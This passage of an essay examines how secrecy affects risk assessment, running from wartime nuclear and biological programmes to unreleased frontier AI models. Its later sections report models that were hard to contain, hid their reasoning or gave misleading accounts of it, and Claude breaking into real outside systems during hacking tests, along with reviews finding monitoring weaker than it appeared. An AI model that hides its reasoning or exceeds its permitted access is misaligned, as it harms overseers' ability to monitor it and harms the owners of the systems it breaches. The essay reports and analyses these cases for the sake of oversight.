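Some critics think the talk of extinction serves the AI companies. In October 2023 Ng accused large technology firms of encouraging the fear to get rules that would burden their smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and such a warning can also advertise the product's power. Nolan reports that smaller AI companies are unhappy with the private rulebook.

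But companies have often fought the rules that this theory says they want. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, and the governor vetoed it. Hinton and Bengio also had no AI company to promote. Companies may well prefer governments to take the danger seriously enough to consult them without imposing binding rules, and the September accord comes close to that arrangement.

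Other critics say that distant dangers distract from present ones. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues answered that AI was already harming people through exploited labour, biased decisions and the concentration of power in a few companies. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether readers are distracted in this way. In their experiments, published in 2025 and involving more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, people who read about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms.

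That is reassuring about readers but is little evidence about budgets. When the British government renamed its AI institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers gave security as the reason, and the extreme risks they mentioned were mostly crime and weapons, so the change is poor evidence that fear of extinction displaced the other subjects. It does show that an institute can stop working on some dangers while it concentrates on others.

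The strongest complaint is that the assessors depend on the companies they assess. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, admire the British institute, whose example ten other countries have followed, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. It could test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, with the safeguards off, because OpenAI allowed it. A company that disliked a result could refuse next time, which gives the assessors a reason to be tactful. The institute also competes for staff with companies that pay more.

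In December 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three proposals before the US Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan proposed the third, the FRONTIER Act. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. None was law by 4 December, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft.

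## What secret and classified programmes do to assessment

Companies decide how much outsiders learn about their unreleased AI models. Governments have made the same decision about weapons and codes for far longer, and they enforce it with criminal law. A classified programme is government work that only people with official clearance may know about, and sometimes even its existence is secret.

Serious assessment can happen in secret, as it did in the MAUD Committee, whose report led the United States to expand its work on the atomic bomb. Secret projects can be good at finding out whether a device works, because the result eventually becomes clear. They are usually worse at judging accidents and wider effects, because few people can check the reasoning and the organisation that wants the device often judges its safety too. People in danger may get no warning, and rivals who cannot see the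 work may assume the worst and speed up their own.

### The question of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer led a small group of physicists who were considering what later became the hydrogen bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything ever known on Earth. He wondered whether the heat could fuse nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea, and whether the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton. Ord recounts that Compton thought it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

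The physicists had to compare the energy that fusion would add to the hot gas with the energy the gas would lose as radiation. If the losses were greater at every temperature, the reaction would die out. Calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that they were, and that the danger had appeared only because Teller had started from very cautious assumptions. In 1946, after the United States had exploded several atomic bombs, Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a classified paper. They reached the same conclusion but called "further work on the subject highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

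The physicists were right, and they took seriously a question others might have laughed at. But Ord objects that their work never got the outside review that even an ordinary academic paper gets, and that they badly wanted the bomb for their own side. He compares their calculation with the one for the 1954 hydrogen bomb test whose fallout reached the *Lucky Dragon*. The designers assumed that the lithium-7 in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the form of lithium they were relying on, and by Ord's figures the explosion was three times as large as predicted.

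The comparison may be unfair to the 1942 group, because predicting the exact power of a new bomb is probably harder than showing that energy losses exceed gains. Outsiders would have needed to see the calculation to judge that. Adrian Kent was able to find the flaw in Brookhaven's safety argument because the laboratory had published the argument.

Germany's secret nuclear programme faced a similar worry but did less about it. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled asking Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit and getting no final answer.

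### The scientists and the use of the bomb

When Vannevar Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt in October 1941, he mentioned that British scientists advised on how to use the atomic bomb. Roosevelt did not want American scientists to do the same, and Bush told the atomic scientists to keep out of policy. General Groves later restricted what each person could learn about the rest of the project. Ord thinks shutting the scientists out was a serious mistake, because they had thought about the consequences far more than the politicians had.

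Some scientists thought about policy anyway. In June 1945 a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, wrote a report. "Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems", which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists dates to 11 June, argued that the United States could not keep its lead through secrecy because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics. It also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control the weapon. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island in front of observers from many countries.

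Compton delivered the report to the War Department with a note pointing out that it ignored the lives a quick end to the war might save. He also sat with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence on the panel that advised the government's committee on the bomb. The four looked for a demonstration that would make Japan surrender and reluctantly concluded that none would. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first been told the full terms of surrender and refused them. According to Ord, the petition never reached Truman. Groves then searched unsuccessfully for evidence that would let him punish Szilard, and even asked Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilard had revealed secrets to the British, as the Nuclear Museum recounts.

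The wartime cases support the claim that scientists need to understand how the government they are advising works. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, who studied these episodes, go further and conclude that expertise, fame, good arguments and access to leaders are not enough, and that only people with the power to make a decision can reliably influence it. That conclusion is too strong, since Paul Berg and his colleagues held no office when they shaped the rules on recombinant DNA.

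Berg's group worked in public, however. Scientists who lose an argument in public can take it to newspapers, legislators or a city council, whereas Szilard could lawfully take his only to the officials who had rejected it. Openness would have let the public debate the Franck committee's forecast of an arms race before the decision to use the bomb. It might still not have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima, because the scientists disagreed among themselves and 85% of Americans told Gallup in August 1945 that they approved of the bombings.

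Officials could also use secrecy against critics after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it. When investigators accused members of a scientists' lobby group of communist sympathies, officials often refused to let the members' lawyers see the evidence, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

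In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. The Soviet Union had joined a 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. An émigré magazine soon reported an accident at a military laboratory in the city, and in 1980 the American government publicly asked for an explanation.

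Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading opponent of biological weapons, advised the CIA on the case that year. He questioned Soviet health officials in Moscow in 1986, and in 1988 Soviet doctors presented their evidence in the United States. Meselson and several other American scientists found the official account plausible.

They had some good reasons. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and contaminated meat had caused outbreaks before. The deaths had gone on for about six weeks, but most experts expected people who inhaled spores on a single day to fall ill within days. The doctors who told the story had treated some of the patients. The American government kept much of its evidence secret, and it had damaged its credibility by accusing the Soviet Union's allies of spraying a poison, known as "yellow rain", over South-East Asia. Meselson and others had shown that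 samples of it were largely bee droppings.

In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that summer. The security police had removed the hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes. These showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team asked families and survivors where each victim had been in early April 1979 and marked the places on a map. Most victims had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, downwind of the military laboratory on 2 April. Animals had died further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Spores can evidently lie dormant in the lungs for weeks, which explained why the deaths had continued for so long.

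Meselson's team published these findings in *Science* in 1994, correcting an account that Meselson himself had found believable. The outside scientists had reasoned sensibly, but from evidence chosen by the people they were relying on. The secrecy very likely led to deaths as well. Many victims fell ill weeks after the release, and if doctors had known the cause on the first day, they could have given antibiotics to everyone downwind.

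### A secret discovery in cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces spent heavily on delivering keys safely. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that sharing a secret key was unnecessary in principle, because a person could publish instructions for locking messages that only they could unlock. Ellis had no practical way to do this, but Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician at the agency, found one in 1973.

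Cocks's method starts with two prime numbers, which the receiver keeps secret, and their product, which the receiver publishes. With the primes 3 and 5, the product is 15. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 15th power, which gives 32,768, and divides by 15. The remainder, 8, is the coded message. The receiver can use the two primes to work out that raising the coded message to the power of 3 will decode it. The cube of 8 is 512, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 15. If the primes were large enough, nobody in 1973 could have worked them out from their product.

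GCHQ did little with the idea because computers were slow and the agency could not be sure the method was safe. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT announced a method close to Cocks's the next year. Such methods came to protect online shopping and banking. GCHQ revealed its earlier work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

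Society lost little, because outsiders published the general idea six years after Ellis had it and a practical method four years after Cocks found his. But the agency had judged public-key cryptography by what its own government needed, and had no reason to consider how a bank might use it. Outside researchers also spent decades trying to break the published methods, which is the main reason to trust them. Nobody can say how typical the case is, because a discovery that is still secret and that no outsider has repeated cannot appear in any list.

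Secret assessors can also be right and still fail to convince outsiders. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency influenced the design of a public encryption standard without explaining why. Many academics suspected that it had hidden a weakness in the standard. In 1990 two of them published a powerful new way of attacking codes and found the standard surprisingly resistant to it. One of the designers later confirmed that his team had known of the attack by 1974 and had kept it secret at the agency's request.

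### What secrecy can protect

Leo Szilard believed that some results were too dangerous to publish, and events partly supported his view. In March 1939 he met Teller and Fermi in New York to decide whether to announce that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish, but the other two outvoted him and he accepted the decision. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to wait and published that April, and within days German officials were meeting in secret.

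Ord uses the New York vote to explain a problem called the unilateralist's curse. If anyone in a group can release something on their own, the most optimistic member decides for everybody. Suppose ten teams each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a result safe to publish, and that they judge independently. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

A vote would make the mistake much rarer, but only if every team agrees to be bound by it, which Joliot-Curie's did not.

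Szilard had more success with graphite, persuading Fermi to keep secret a measurement showing that it would work in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, whose supply the Allies could attack. Fermi's secrecy may not have helped to keep Hitler from getting the bomb, because the Germans might have overlooked his measurement even if he had published it. Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in *Physical Review*, a leading American journal, in 1940, and as Ord notes, the Germans seem not to have noticed it.

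Secrecy about plutonium also had mixed results. In May 1940 the American physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a draft describing how to make it in a reactor for use in a bomb, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists had the same idea two months later, but the Soviet programme did not have the idea until spies supplied it in 1943.

The most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Until Hiroshima proved this to everyone, a government that doubted it had reason to hold back, because it could spend a fortune and get nothing.

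Some findings are more directly dangerous because a small group could use them. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of how researchers had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets. It reversed its advice the next year, after the researchers revised their papers, and both papers appeared in full. The board had considered only a narrow kind of secrecy, under which everyone could know that the work existed and argue about its risks without knowing how to repeat it.

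### The case for openness

Niels Bohr opposed scientific secrecy in 1939 as a threat to peaceful relations between countries. By 1944 he was urging the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, so that Stalin would see them as partners rather than a threat. Roosevelt seemed to agree and sent him to Churchill, who angrily refused. That September, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note rejecting Bohr's proposal. When Einstein suggested bypassing them and alerting scientists in the main countries, Bohr said they should respect wartime security, according to CERN Courier.

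Churchill's atomic secrets were much less secure than he thought. In September 1941 a British official named John Cairncross sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, at about the time American scientists first heard of its contents from Mark Oliphant. By 1944 the head of the Soviet bomb project had some 3,000 pages of recently stolen documents to read. Historians often estimate that spying saved the project one or two years.

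In a letter to Truman in September 1945, Bush warned of "a secret arms race on atomic energy". He added, in a passage the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes in his interview with Grace, that any scientific finding America hid from Russia would also be hidden from "the major portion of American scientists". Russia would still learn a good deal through spies, but those American scientists would learn nothing. Bush wanted to share scientific knowledge but not the details of how to build the bomb.

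Ignorance of a rival's work can also be frightening. From late 1942 American officials worried that German reactors might be producing radioactive material to poison Allied food supplies, though Germany had no working reactor. By mid-1943 leading scientists were working out how America could poison food the same way, and had chosen the most suitable substances. They stopped after deciding that Germany was unlikely to try it.

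But openness could have made the race worse. Ord points out that if German leaders had known the scale of the American effort in 1942, they would probably have expanded their own programme. Whether news of a rival's progress calms or alarms people depends on how close the rival is. Bohr's plan looks attractive in hindsight mainly because the Soviet Union already knew so much, and nobody can tell whether the plan would have prevented the Cold War.

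Mirror life is an easier case for openness. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) call secrecy about it "infeasible and destabilizing". The materials and skills are available around the world, so a government could not stop others from doing the work by hiding its own. A secret programme, or even the suspicion of one, could start the competition that everyone should want to avoid. They advise the United States to share its risk assessments, above all with China, and to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying.

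Unlike the first atomic bomb, a mirror bacterium that infected everyone would give its owner no advantage. The main danger of openness is that a government or group might read the warnings and believe it could control mirror life as a weapon. Kalra and colleagues accept that some might believe this. Scientists have already described the hazard in public, so it is too late to hide the idea, but researchers could still withhold specific methods.

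### How outsiders notice a hidden programme

Soviet physicists realised that America was probably building a bomb when papers on fission became scarce in American journals. Ord dates this to 1940, but early 1942 is more likely. American physicists only began to screen their papers systematically in mid-1940, so the gap would have taken time to notice. In the best-known account, Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh in early 1942 to see whether anyone had responded to a discovery he had published in 1940. He found no replies and almost nothing on fission from the leading Americans. That April he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

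Moscow already had its spies' reports by then, so the empty journals were not its only clue. It got another after the American government published an official account of the bomb project in August 1945. A later version left out a sentence about a problem that can stop a reactor from working. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

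Chris Phoenix, a supporter of molecular manufacturing, thinks a modern project might leave no such gap in the journals. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*, he describes two ways the technology could arrive. A government could develop it in secret, designing products in advance so that they were ready as soon as the tools existed. Such a project would need physicists and chemists but not famous ones, so nobody would notice that they had stopped publishing. Alternatively, hobbyists and academics could develop it openly, piece by piece.

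Phoenix once thought open work was more dangerous than secret work, but he changed his mind. A factory that copied itself every day would become about a billion factories in 30 days (2³⁰). A country that secretly reached that point first could arm itself overwhelmingly, and a rival that feared this might attack before it happened. Open work would be slower, give society time to adjust, and be less likely to leave one country far ahead.

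Adam Marblestone, a scientist at MIT, disagreed about detection the following week. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* records his view that outsiders would notice gaps in chemical shipments, budgets and researchers' time. He also expected a secret project to be inefficient, because early progress in a field depends on lucky discoveries that a central plan would not allow for. He gave the example of DNA origami, a way of folding DNA into chosen shapes.

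Historical cases only partly support Marblestone. Large projects do leave traces, but someone has to look for them and interpret them correctly. Soviet spies learned a great deal about the Manhattan Project, while German spies apparently learned little. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in what looked like a civilian drug industry. Western governments had suspicions, but they did not grasp the programme's size until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

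Missing papers would be a weak sign of a secret AI programme, because the leading companies already publish little about their best models. Training such a model in secret would require an enormous number of specialised chips and the electricity to run them, which would be hard to hide. But ordinary data centres need the same things, and a satellite photograph cannot show what the chips are doing.

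### Unreleased AI models

By late 2026 the public could not use the most capable AI models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than those they had released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Employees disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

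OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is correct, because a company that uses a model for its own research still gives it access to valuable systems. The sources were anonymous and may have been more worried than their colleagues. Readers cannot check what the sources said, but they can check one claim about the models' power, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

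Companies have begun to let outsiders examine some of this work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with parts removed, covers a model identified only as "Model 2". The evaluation group METR read the fuller internal version. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion on whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their makers' wishes. METR agreed with the company that the risk as of July was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

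A member of the public who read only the published report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But the reviewers had only Anthropic's own report to work from, so they could not have found a problem that the company had missed or left out.

METR had much wider access for a second study, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, although the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. This time, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D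 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is Szilard's argument, and it has some merit, because instructions for speeding up AI research could worsen a race. Withholding them also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

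In one case readers can see how the public and private versions of a report differed. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was "plausible" that the figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Both versions were accurate, but the public one sounded more certain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

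### Company secrets and state secrets

Much less is public about governments' classified work on AI. In October 2024 the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security with a classified annex. In June 2025 Anthropic announced models built for American agencies that handle classified information, and the next month the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These announcements show that the American government wants to use advanced AI in secret work, but not whether anyone independent has assessed the risks or whether any government is secretly training a leading model of its own.

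People often treat a company's confidentiality and a state's classification as the same obstacle, but they differ in ways that matter to an assessor.

| | Company confidentiality | State classification |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Contracts and trade-secret law | Security rules backed by criminal law |
| Who can lift it | The company, a court or a legislature | Mainly the government that imposed it |
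| What an employee risks by talking | Dismissal or a lawsuit | Prison and the loss of clearance |
| Who can normally look inside | Anyone the company invites | People with clearance and an official need to know |

Company secrecy is easier to break than government secrecy. Two dozen people spoke to Axios about unreleased models, while sources for a similar article about a classified project would have risked prosecution. A legislature can also order companies to disclose information without revealing any military secret. If a government took over the most advanced AI work, reviewers such as METR would need clearance to continue and might no longer be able to publish even a redacted opinion.

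### Ways to check secret work

Outside reviewers with security clearances can examine secret work without exposing it. Since 1960 a group of academic scientists called JASON has advised the American government in this way. In 1995 a JASON panel with access to bomb designs concluded that the country could keep its existing nuclear weapons reliable without further test explosions. President Clinton backed a complete ban on testing that August. The Office of Technology Assessment's classified study of missile defence reached Congress, though the Defense Department blocked parts of the public version.

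The organisation under review usually chooses the reviewers and can remove them. In 1949 an advisory committee chaired by Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman went ahead, and in 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's clearance, partly because of that opposition. One modest safeguard comes from the terms of METR's second study, under which Anthropic could remove confidential material, but METR could say that material had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. Ord suggests another safeguard that would work even in wartime. A second team would independently repeat a crucial safety calculation, and a third would argue as strongly as it could against going ahead.

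Preparing for a reviewer can uncover mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its models' behaviour in hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of records. Staff found these in August while assembling material for the reviewer, METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, dating from January.

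Inspectors can ask for things the organisation did not choose to show them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The Biological Weapons Convention still has nothing comparable. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its biological sites, but it never opened the military ones, including the laboratory in Yekaterinburg. Inspection therefore depends on a government's continued consent. Companies are less able to refuse, so a law placing government evaluators inside them, as the proposed SAFE AI Act would, could achieve more than a treaty has.

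Disclosure duties need fewer experts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and to send it regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries matter most for unreleased models, because rules that apply only when a product goes on sale do not cover them. The state may keep these reports confidential, so the public still relies on officials to read them and act. A company also has to recognise an incident before it can report it, and Anthropic at first failed to recognise the January break-in.

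Whistleblowers can reveal what an organisation has missed or hidden. American law protects people who give trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that this is not enough, because much of what worries them is legal. SB 53 partly meets this objection by protecting certain employees who report a serious danger to public safety, whether or not it breaks another law. People in classified work have a narrower route, through an inspector general to a few members of Congress. The Soviet Union had no such route, and Abramova and Grinberg kept their samples for 13 years before they could show them to an outside scientist.
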